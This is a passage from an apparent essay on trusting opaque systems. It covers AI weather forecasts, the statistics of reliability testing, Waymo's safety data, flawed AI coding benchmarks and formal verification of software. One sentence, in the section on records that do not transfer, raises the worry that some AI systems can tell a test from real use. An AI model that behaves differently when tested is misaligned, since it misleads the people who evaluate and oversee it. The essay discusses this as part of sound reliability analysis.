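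ECMWF scores ensembles with the continuous ranked probability score, where lower is better. For forecasts x₁ to xₘ and an actual value y, one common form is the average of |xᵢ − y| minus half the average of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs (i, j). Suppose three forecasts for tomorrow's temperature are 2, 4 and 6 degrees, and the actual temperature is 5. Their average error is 5/3 and half the average difference between them is 8/9, so the score is about 0.8. If all three had been 4 degrees, the score would have been 1, because the forecast was too confident. If they had been −4, 4 and 12, the score would have been about 2.1, because they were too spread out to be of much use.

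The opaque system mostly does better on scores like these. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that the AIFS is more accurate than the physics-based system for most measurements at the surface and higher up, with medium-range errors typically 5 to 15 per cent lower. Its rain forecasts are about 10 per cent better, which makes them as good as those the physics-based system produces half a day to a day closer to the event. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but it tends to make them too weak, and its intensity errors are generally larger than those of the physics-based system.

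ECMWF found that the ensemble's scores improved by up to 25 per cent, but that its temperature forecasts were also worse high in the atmosphere, where the pressure is 100 hectopascals, about a tenth of that at sea level. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* warns of physically impossible patterns in forecasts beyond ten days, especially under high ground such as the Andes. Such a list gives users some practical help with the generality problem. For example, an emergency planner can take the AIFS seriously on where a cyclone will land and use another source for the strength of its winds.

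Checks on forecasts are not always independent of the systems being compared. Forecasters often compare a forecast with an "analysis", a reconstruction of the weather that combines observations with the physics-based model. ECMWF found that for the first part of the forecast period, the AIFS ensemble could look worse than the physics-based one when both were judged against the physics-based model's own analyses, which in effect favoured that model. The disadvantage disappeared when ECMWF used readings from weather stations and balloons instead.

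The AIFS also depends on the older, physics-based system for its starting conditions, so a change to that system can affect it. When ECMWF upgraded the physics-based system in 2026, it retrained the AIFS on data that included output from the new version. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that scores still fell in places, most of all in the Arctic. ECMWF attributes one weakness of the retrained system to a probable shortage of data on winter sea ice. The retraining did help, since the retrained AIFS did better than the old one when ECMWF started both from the same new data.

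When a system is retrained, users have to decide how much of its earlier record still applies. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, proposes that a retrained system is still the same system if it performs the same function, is held to the same standards of trustworthiness and meets them to a compatible degree. That seems a sensible use of "same", but it doesn't let users skip any tests, because they can't apply the criterion until they know how well the new version performs.

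### Storms that are not in the data

Daily scoring can show that forecast cyclones are too weak, but not why. In 2026, the Met Office's *New research shows AI can produce trustworthy, physically realistic weather forecasts* described a general cause of such faults. Models trained only to minimise average error tend to blur sharp features such as cold fronts and storm centres. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass over a town or miss it, so the pressure there will be either 960 or 1,000 hectopascals. A forecast of 980 will be wrong by 20 either way, giving a squared error of 400. A forecast of 960 will be exactly right half the time and wrong by 40 the other half, giving an average squared error of 800. A model trained to minimise squared error therefore learns to forecast 980, a pressure that will not occur. Blurring may partly explain why the AIFS makes cyclones too weak. Its coarser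 grid, with points 31 kilometres apart compared with 9 for the physics-based system, may also contribute.

This explanation is useful even though it doesn't describe any particular connection in the network. It gives forecasters reason to be suspicious of the network's forecasts of intense, compact storms, including kinds on which they have not yet scored it. It also suggests a remedy, because researchers can use their understanding of the weather to improve a network they cannot read. The Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute changed how they trained their own model, FastNet, to preserve the right distribution of energy between large and small features. ECMWF likewise found that building physical constraints into the AIFS substantially improved its rain forecasts.

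Explanation matters most for events that have left no record. ECMWF trained the AIFS ensemble mainly on 44 years of weather, from 1979 to 2022. An event that strikes a given place once in 1,000 years on average has about a 4 per cent chance of appearing there in that time (1 − 0.999⁴⁴ ≈ 0.043). A year of daily testing will probably not include one either, even if the scores are excellent. The training data may include similar events elsewhere, but whether the model can use them is an open question for each kind of event.

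Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this in 2025 with an earlier AI weather model, FourCastNet. They trained one version on all the data and others on data with strong tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) removed, either worldwide or from a single ocean region. All the versions forecast the world's weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones from anywhere could not accurately forecast those of category 5. Versions trained without them in only one region had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because they had learned from storms in other oceans. The result shows that a model's general scores can stay just as high even when it cannot forecast the most dangerous events, though it does not show how the AIFS, a different model, would handle an unprecedented storm.

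A physics-based model has an advantage here because its equations should hold for a storm stronger than any on record. The advantage is limited, since no such model consists only of well-established physics. Haiden (2026) shows that the errors in the older system's temperature forecasts are complex and vary strongly with the season. ECMWF plans to reduce them by tuning parameters such as how readily trees lose water, but values that work in ordinary summers may not work in an extreme one.

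Hume's problem also applies to the equations, because experience is our only reason to expect air to keep obeying them. But physicists have tested those laws in laboratories, engines and wind tunnels as well as in 44 years of weather. So if the two systems disagree about the strength of an unprecedented cyclone, forecasters have good reason to prepare for the stronger storm, even if the AIFS has scored better all year.

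## How much testing a claim of reliability needs

Forecasters learn little from daily scoring about storms that come once in 1,000 years, and other systems have the same problem. The rarer a failure must be to be acceptable, the longer people must test a system to find out whether the failure is that rare.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Suppose a user gains B if a system works, loses L if it fails, and neither gains nor loses anything if she does without it. As with the branch over the chasm, she should rely on the system only if the probability of failure is below B/(B + L).

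A film recommendation does not have to be very reliable. If a good film adds as much to someone's evening at home as a bad one takes away, B equals L, and she should follow any service that is wrong less than half the time. On a rare night out, a bad film might take away three times as much as a good one would add, and the limit then falls to one in four. She should therefore follow a service that is wrong 40 per cent of the time when she is staying in, but not when she is going out.

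Brakes have to be far more reliable. Suppose driving to work instead of taking the bus gains her 1 unit of value, and a crash caused by brake failure would lose her 10 million. Driving is then worthwhile only if the brakes fail on fewer than about one in 10 million trips. If she brakes 100 times per trip, the chance of failure each time must be below about one in a billion.

The rule assumes that whoever gains from the system also bears its losses. A pedestrian gains nothing from the driver's quicker journey, so a risk that is acceptable to the driver may be unacceptable to the pedestrian.

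### The length of a clean test

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that one use does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through n uses without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5 per cent or less, a system that bad would probably have failed at some point, so a clean run is good evidence that the system is better. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

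n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Five good recommendations in a row are enough to show with 95 per cent confidence that a film service is wrong less than half the time. At the same confidence, showing a failure rate below one in 100 takes 299 tests without a failure, and showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes 2,995.

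The rule also works in reverse, by turning a run of successes into an upper limit on the failure rate. The alien object suggested 500 good dinners, which shows that it suggests a bad one less than about 0.6 per cent of the time, as long as the ingredients keep coming from the supermarket.

These numbers apply only if the test produces no failures. If testers see one failure, they need about 4.7/p uses in total to support the same claim, and if they see two, they need about 6.3/p.

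"95 per cent confidence" means that a system that misses the limit has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a system that passed meets the limit. If 100 companies each submit a system that just misses the limit, about five will pass by luck, and a customer who hears only from those five will be misled by their clean records.

### One failure in a billion hours

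The most familiar requirement for critical equipment in civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) do not think this is excessive. If one critical system only just met the requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

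By the rule of three, showing through testing that a system fails no more than once per billion hours on average would take three billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines running continuously. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a requirement ten times as strict, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that a system that only just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait to 114 years, but they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten.

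Some systems are easier to test because they make fewer decisions. If a program receives only one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's wait falls to 1.3 years. This helps with the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, which hardly ever has to act, but not with flight control, where the program handles ten or more inputs every second. British guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that reactor shutdown software would fail less than once in 10,000 emergencies, and about 30,000 simulations without a failure would support that figure. But *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that by 2011 the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion emergencies, a claim that would take three billion simulations without a failure to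 support.

Testers can also improve a program by repairing the faults they find during the test. But the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, and the later ones take longer and longer to find. In a military-style command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. They also cite data on some large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years. When Butler and Finelli extended the trend in one experimental program to see how long it would take to become safe enough for an aircraft, they found that the 23rd bug alone would have taken about 340,000 years to appear.

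A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. To be sure it has not, testers must run the repaired program for a long time without failures, which means repeating much of the earlier testing.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in ten billion hours. This calculation depends on the assumption of independence, which Butler and Finelli show is hard to test. Suppose two versions actually fail together once in ten million hours because some inputs are difficult for every team. Testers could run the system for 100 years and would probably never see this happen. They might then conclude that the versions fail independently and claim the system is hundreds of times as safe as it is.

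The aviation guidelines of the early 1990s set no failure rate for software because no available method could estimate one with enough confidence. They prescribed good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini thought this left a gap, because nobody had shown that good practice achieves a rate of one failure in a billion hours. That gap remains, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

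The software in airliners may still be safe, because a system can be extremely reliable even if no one can show it in advance. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of American telephone switches, which reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. People learned how reliable the switches were by using a great many of them for years, so the first customers could not have known.

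### What a clean record predicts

The rule of three can be used to work out which systems would probably have failed a test. A user is more likely to want to know the chance that the system will keep working. To calculate that, she has to start with some view of how reliable the system might be, then update that view using the test results.

Suppose she has no idea, and treats every success rate between zero and 100 per cent as equally likely. Call the unknown success rate s. The chance of n successes in a row is sⁿ, so after seeing them she should weight each possible rate by sⁿ. To make the weights add up to one, she multiplies them by n + 1. The chance of m further successes is then the average of sᵐ under these weights:

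∫₀¹ (n + 1)sⁿ · sᵐ ds = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

With m = 1, the probability is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after eight good dinners she should give the ninth a 90 per cent chance of being good. With m = n, it is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is 52 per cent after ten successes and barely over 50 per cent after 1,000. However long the clean record is, she should think the system about as likely as not to fail before it matches that record again. Littlewood and Strigini get exactly one half for a system that runs continuously.

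A tester who wants to be 95 per cent sure of no failures can predict only about a nineteenth as many trips as the system has already completed without one. After 1,900 trips without a failure, that means the next 100.

This will seem too pessimistic to anyone who has used a lift, because it rests on the assumption that we know nothing about the system beforehand. Before a new lift's first trip, nobody thinks it is as likely to work 10 per cent of the time as 99 per cent of the time. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the assumption is unrealistic, so they also consider someone who already has a view of the system's reliability. She needs an even chance that the system will run for a million hours without failing, and she has seen it run for 1,000. In their example, she can be that confident only if she already put the chance at 46 per cent before the test. The 1,000 hours without failure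 added four percentage points, so her confidence comes almost entirely from what she believed beforehand.

Physics can justify relying on a lift under loads that nobody has tested. A steel cable that holds five tonnes will hold one, so a single hard test covers every lighter load, and engineers can add a safety margin by using a thicker cable than they need. Software usually allows neither. A calendar program that is correct in 2023 and 2025 may still go wrong on 29 February 2024, and programmers can't give it a safety margin like the cable's.

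A developer's past successes can also give some confidence, but the same formula limits how much. If a company has used its method on eight projects and all eight turned out extremely reliable, the chance that the ninth will too is 90 per cent, assuming that the projects are alike and that we knew nothing about the method beforehand. That leaves a one in ten chance that the software is not good enough, which is high for an airliner.

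Littlewood and Strigini meant these arguments to show that each claim of reliability needs a certain amount of evidence, which a developer may or may not have the resources to gather. In 2011 they complained that people kept wrongly citing the arguments as setting a fixed limit on what anyone can show, often a failure probability of one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

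Testing is more promising for driverless cars than for aircraft software, because car crashes are common enough to count. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the formula for a clean test, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years.

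This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies and would show only that the cars are no worse than people. To measure the death rate, testers have to wait for some deaths. If they count x deaths, chance alone can easily shift the count by about 1.96 × √x in either direction. To keep that shift within 20 per cent of x, they have to count about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

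If the cars really are 20 per cent safer than people, a test with an 80 per cent chance of showing it, at the usual level of confidence, would take about 11 billion miles, or roughly 500 years for the same fleet. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* models a scenario in which cars go on sale when they are only 10 per cent safer than people, and estimates that they would save 1.1 million lives by 2070, partly because they would go on improving. That is a serious argument against waiting for perfection, but by Kalra and Paddock's formula, confirming that the cars were 10 per cent safer would take about 51 billion miles of test driving.

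Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they are easier to measure. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a test with no reported injuries would need 3.9 million miles, and that a test to show a 20 per cent improvement would need 161 million.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now driven that far. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Waymo's own analysis, published on its safety site, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes involving an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer involving a serious injury or a death. Both figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

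The injury figure is based on a lot of data. Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes, while Waymo would expect about 1,020 from human drivers. The human number is adjusted for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's cars still had about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than expected from human drivers.

The 95 per cent figure is less precise than it looks because it rests on very few crashes. Waymo's percentages imply that its cars had about three serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. If we take the human figure as exact, a count of three is consistent with any true reduction from about 85 to 99 per cent. Even 85 per cent would be a large improvement. The evidence from single cities is weaker. Waymo lists a 100 per cent reduction in Atlanta because its cars had no serious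 crashes there, but they had driven only 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about 15 per cent of the time.

Earlier reports gave similar results. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* describes a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles that found 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries. Waymo reported 92 per cent fewer serious or fatal crashes at 170 million miles and 94 per cent fewer at 220 million. Each total includes the miles in the one before, so these results are not separate confirmations.

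The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the institute's study, published in July 2026, covered 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute found 68 per cent fewer crashes than among human drivers in the same areas, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the study supports Waymo's latest figures but does not verify them, because it covers fewer than a fifth of the miles.

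Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) mentions federal records of 797 crashes in six months. That total is less alarming than it sounds, because Waymo has to report any physical contact, and in about 41 per cent of its reported vehicle-to-vehicle and single-vehicle collisions, the impact changed no vehicle's speed by even one mile an hour. Critics also object that the company compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. That comparison suits someone choosing between a robotaxi and a lift home from an average driver, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the software drives better than an alert person in a new car with automatic emergency braking.

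Waymo's record provides the least evidence about deaths. Its total of 271.3 million miles is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure is for a run with no deaths, and Waymo's headline category combines deaths with serious injuries. The human death rate they used also covers every kind of American road, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Clubic says that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. If its cars halve the human death rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula suggests that about 1.1 billion miles would be enough to show it, though the formula is rough when it involves only about six deaths. Waymo added about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, and at that pace it would reach 1.1 billion in a little over four years.

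The record also does not cover all conditions. Auto.cz notes that it almost never snows in the five areas and that the comparison does not adjust for some factors, such as the time of day. The generality problem applies here too, because the cars' advantage varies with the type of crash. They had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The safety researcher Phil Koopman, quoted by Infobae, worries that combined figures give too little weight to unusual cases. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, says that American crash reporting is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Harkey's concern is more pressing, since Waymo is entering new cities and its record in Phoenix is only partial evidence of how its cars will do elsewhere.

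A resident of San Francisco therefore has good evidence that a Waymo is less likely than an average driver to injure her on an ordinary city trip, but that evidence does not yet extend to trips in Minneapolis in January.

### When a record does not transfer

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The official inquiry traced the loss to software that engineers had taken from the previous rocket, Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

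The software was part of the system that tracks the rocket's position and direction. It converted a number related to the rocket's sideways speed into a format that could hold no value above 32,767. Ariane 4 never came near that limit. The engineers knew that some conversions had no protection against numbers that were too large, but had judged that those numbers would stay small. Ariane 5 flew a different path and picked up sideways speed much faster. The number went over the limit and the unit shut down. A backup unit running the same software had shut down for the same reason a moment earlier. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engines as far as they would go.

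The flights of Ariane 4 were sound evidence of how the software behaved on Ariane 4. Another hundred would have strengthened that evidence without revealing the fault, because none would have reached the sideways speed that exposed it. A simulation of Ariane 5's actual path could have found it in an afternoon. The formula n ≈ 3/p assumes that test conditions resemble those of later use.

Even a difference in weather between testing and use can make a claim of reliability wrong. Suppose a delivery robot always gets stuck on flooded streets but otherwise never fails. Its maker tests it on 3,000 trips in a dry town where one trip in 10,000 meets a flood. The robot has about a 74 per cent chance of completing them all without failure. If it does, the maker can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails less than once in 1,000 trips. In a rainy town where one trip in 100 meets a flood,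 it will fail once in 100 trips, ten times the claimed limit.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can't convert a program's reliability in one setting into its reliability in another, because they have no good measure of how demanding a setting is. With AI systems, another worry is that some can tell a test from real use. But the record of Ariane's software failed to transfer even though the software couldn't make that distinction.

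### When the test is wrong

Faster computers now allow far more tests than in 1993, at least in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini observe that once there are plenty of tests, the main doubt is whether the equipment that runs them and the method for marking the answers are correct.

If a checker misses half of all failures, a buyer can compensate by requiring twice as many clean tests, but no amount of testing can compensate for a checker that reports success whatever happens. Suppose she thinks a system is equally likely to be good or bad, and there is a 1 per cent chance that her checker is broken in this way. After a million clean results, she should still think there is about a 1 per cent chance that the system is bad, and another billion would hardly change that.

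Tests of AI systems have had faults of this sort. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems widely used to compare AI models. A model writes a repair for a piece of software, and automatic tests check whether the repair works. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4 per cent of them, the tests were flawed and rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability. The same year, it audited a harder set, SWE-bench Pro, which also had faults.

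Flawed tests make a model look worse than it is, while having seen the problems before makes it look better, and the two errors do not cancel out predictably. A model that solved every problem without remembering the answers might still lose marks on up to 82 of the 500 and score about 84 per cent. A model that scored higher might be better at programming, or it might have remembered the answers that the faulty tests accept, and we could not find out which by running all 500 problems another thousand times.

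### Succeeding half the time

A sound test can measure something other than dependability. The evaluator METR reports a "time horizon" for each AI model it tests, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. In 2026, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks cannot measure that far.

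Sixteen hours is two days of skilled work, and a few years earlier the best models had horizons of minutes. But a 50 per cent chance of success is a low standard, suited to something like a film recommendation. By the rule B/(B + L), someone who cannot check the result should rely on the model for a task that long only if she would lose less from a failure than she would gain from a success. If she wants the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time, its horizon drops to about three hours. Even then, the loss from a failure must be less than four times the gain from a success. A project that needs ten such tasks to go right in a row has about an 11 per cent chance of succeeding if failures are independent.

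Suppose she wants to show that the model fails on fewer than one in 100 tasks that take a person 16 hours. The model would have to complete 299 such tasks without a failure. If someone had to do each task once to find out how long it takes, that would require almost 4,800 hours of skilled work before the model was tested.

The same model can be worth using long before anyone has done this. If a programmer gives it a 16-hour job and can check the result in ten minutes, she loses ten minutes when it is wrong. A colleague who can find a mistake only after customers have lost money has a much larger L, and neither horizon is nearly good enough for him.

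## Proof, independent checks and what they leave to be trusted

A test gives evidence only about inputs like those the testers tried, whereas a proof can cover every input. Suppose a program has to return the larger of two whole numbers, each 32 binary digits long. There are about 18 billion billion possible pairs, so testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take 585 years. Someone reading the program can prove it correct in a minute by checking that it gives the right answer both when the first number is at least as large as the second and when it isn't.

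### How to prove that a program works

Formal verification puts reasoning about a program into a form that a computer can check. Someone first writes a specification, which states in a logical language what the program must do. For a program that returns the larger of two numbers, the specification must require that the result is at least as large as each input and that it is one of the two inputs. Without the second condition, a program that always returned the largest number the machine can hold would satisfy the specification.

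The next step is to build a model of the program from rules about what each instruction does. In this model, the result is a if a ≥ b, and b otherwise. The proof derives the specification from the model. If a ≥ b, then a is at least as large as both inputs and is one of them. If a < b, the same is true of b.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a step in a proof only if it follows from earlier steps by a short list of logical rules. Its core can be a few thousand lines long even when the proofs run to hundreds of thousands. Nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof, because a sound checker will reject any invalid step.

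A proof that a program is correct depends as much on its model of the computer as on its reasoning. Jon Bentley's *Programming Pearls* (1986) argued carefully that a program for searching a sorted list was correct, but the argument treated positions in the list as ordinary whole numbers, which have no upper limit. The program repeatedly checks the middle of the part that remains, and finds the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. Twenty years later, the engineer Joshua Bloch reported that his own version, in the standard Java library, failed on lists of more than about a billion entries because the sum could exceed 2,147,483,647, the largest number the variable could hold, and turn negative.

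### seL4 and CompCert

The best-known verified program is seL4, the kernel, or core, of an operating system. It controls which programs can use which parts of a computer's memory, so an error in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described the proof in *seL4* (2009). The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, a common programming language, and 600 lines of lower-level assembly code. The proof was some 200,000 lines long, about 23 for each line of C. The team spent roughly 20 person-years on the proof, including building tools for it, and about two designing and writing the kernel.

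The proof shows that the kernel's C code does only what the specification allows. As long as the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or writes to memory it should not touch. Earlier testing and use had found 16 defects in the code, and the proof effort found another 144.

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler (the program that translates C into machine instructions), the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were all correct. In 2013, Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Klein removed the assumption about the compiler for one type of processor by proving that the compiled kernel matched the C code. Other researchers proved that seL4 can stop one program from reading another's secrets, but their proof didn't cover what a program might infer from how long operations take. In 2018, the Spectre attacks showed that programs could extract secrets from ordinary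 processors by timing operations. The theorem was still true, but a casual reader might have thought it ruled out such attacks.

Compilers provide a good comparison between proved and unproved software. CompCert, by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, is a C compiler with a proof that the translated program behaves as the original should. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes a tool that generates random C programs. Xuejun Yang and colleagues ran each program through several compilers and compared the answers. If two answers differed, at least one compiler was wrong. Over three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers.

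The few bugs that testing found in CompCert were in parts the proof did not cover or in what it assumed. Some were in the part that first reads the C program, which Leroy's team had not then verified. Another arose because CompCert's description of a processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. The tests found no bugs in the middle of the compiler, though every other compiler tested had bugs there, and six years of computer time produced no wrong translations from the newest version. Random testing cannot show that no bugs are left, but finding none where the same tests found many in other compilers is strong evidence that the proof made the difference.

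Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2017 in three verified systems that run across several computers. Most of the 16 bugs they found were in the unverified code connecting the proved parts to the outside world. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools.

### Whether people should believe a proof that nobody reads

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis doubted that proofs about programs would ever deserve much confidence. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process. Colleagues read the proof, explain it to one another and use the result in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. They thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to do this, so the mistakes in them would remain.

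The usual reply is that a checker applies the same rules to every line, however long the proof. Nobody has to read all 200,000 lines of the seL4 proof, so people can concentrate on the specification and on the checker, which many other projects also use. Human readers struggle with long proofs in mathematics too. According to Science News' *Math long resisted a digital disruption. AI is poised to change that*, reviewers could not fully check Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof about the densest way to stack spheres, so he spent 2003 to 2014 producing a version that a computer could verify. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that the start-up Axiom Math had found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing a famous classification theorem. According to the company, all 96 were minor and correctable, so the social process had let through many small errors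 but apparently no serious ones.

The objection still applies to specifications. seL4's specification is nearly 5,000 lines long, more than half the length of the C code, and a checker cannot determine whether it describes the kernel people want. People have to decide that by reading it and arguing about it, much as De Millo and his colleagues described.

### Whether a proof can be about a physical machine

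James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform when it runs. A proof concerns an abstract model, but a running program is a physical process, and logic alone cannot establish what a physical object will do.

Fetzer is right, but his conclusion applies equally to an engineer's calculations for a bridge. The calculations cannot guarantee that the steel is sound, but they can rule out a design that would collapse even with sound steel. A proof likewise removes one source of failure and leaves others. The others may be easier to investigate, because any of the millions of programs that run on the same processor might expose a fault in it. In 1994, a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions wrong, because a few entries were missing from a table inside it. A flawless proof about a program that used division would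 not have revealed this fault, because it would have relied on the assumption that the chip divided correctly. Intel set aside $475 million for replacements, and chip-makers began to use formal proofs on their arithmetic circuits.

Physical trials can also test whether a proof's assumptions hold well enough in practice. In a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, organisers gave professional attackers control of one part of a computer running seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. The attackers could not reach the flight controls from there.

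### Whether source code can vouch for itself

A reader who has studied every line of a program still depends on the compiler that turns it into machine instructions. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how an attacker could exploit this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the program that checks passwords, it added a secret password of his own. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed, so he made a second change. Whenever the compiler compiled a new copy of itself, it inserted both changes. He could then delete both from the source code, and anyone who used the altered compiler on the clean source would still get another altered compiler.

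A proof about the password program's source code would not reveal the trick, and a compiler containing such a trick could also tamper with a proof checker. In David A. Wheeler's countermeasure, a user compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler contains no such trick, the final output should match it bit for bit. To defeat the test, an attacker would have had to plant a matching trick in the second compiler, which the user can choose long after the attack.

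Wheeler's method shows that a compiler matches its source code, but not that the source code is harmless or that users have installed what the reviewers read. In 2024, an engineer discovered a back door in xz, a compression tool found on many Linux computers. The attacker had contributed useful work for more than two years and become a co-maintainer. Part of the back door was only in the release files he prepared, not in the public source code where reviewers would normally look.

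Someone who uses a verified program therefore still depends on the following:

- The specification describes what she needs.
- The model of the programming language and the processor is accurate.
- The parts outside the proof work.
- The proof checker is sound, and nobody has tampered with it or the compiler.
- The copy she runs is the one the proof is about.
- The physical machine works as designed.

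Her remaining doubt can be no greater than the sum of her doubts about these items. Suppose she puts the chance of a serious mistake at 2 per cent for the specification, 0.1 per cent for the hardware and 0.01 per cent for the checker, and has no other doubts. Her remaining doubt is then at most 2.11 per cent. A perfect checker would lower that limit by only 0.01 percentage points, so she would do better to have someone else read the specification.

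### Checking the answer instead of its source

Sometimes people can check an answer directly, without assessing the system that produced it. By the end of the nineteenth century, mathematicians knew that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was not prime, but nobody knew its factors. In 1903, Frank Nelson Cole showed a meeting of the American Mathematical Society that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. He is said to have spent three years of Sundays finding the two numbers, but anyone can multiply them in a few minutes, and the check is equally convincing however the numbers were found.

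A good enough check makes even an unreliable source useful. Suppose a program gives 10,000 answers and only 60 per cent are right. A check that passes every right answer and one wrong answer in 1,000 will accept 6,000 right answers and about four wrong ones. A tired reviewer who also passes every right answer, but passes one wrong answer in five, will accept 800 wrong ones, so about 12 per cent of the accepted answers will be wrong.

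A source that can keep submitting answers is harder to guard against. If each wrong answer has an independent one in 1,000 chance of passing, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 1,000 wrong answers will pass. Some proof checkers have had flaws that let people prove falsehoods. These checkers don't fail at random as in the example, but an AI that submits thousands of attempts is more likely than a person to hit a flaw by accident. Running the finished proof through a second, independently written checker reduces that risk.

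### Elections that do not depend on the software

Ronald Rivest and John Wack applied this idea to voting in 2006. They call a voting system software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the outcome. A machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this test, because a fault could alter the only record. A system in which voters mark paper ballots by hand and scanners count them can pass, if officials check the scanners' results against the paper.

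A risk-limiting audit can check an election result without recounting every ballot. Suppose 100,000 people vote, and the scanners report that Adams beat Baker by 55,000 to 45,000. Officials choose a risk limit of 5 per cent, which means that if Adams did not win, the audit has at most a 5 per cent chance of confirming the reported result. If the audit does not confirm it, officials count all the ballots by hand and correct the result if it was wrong.

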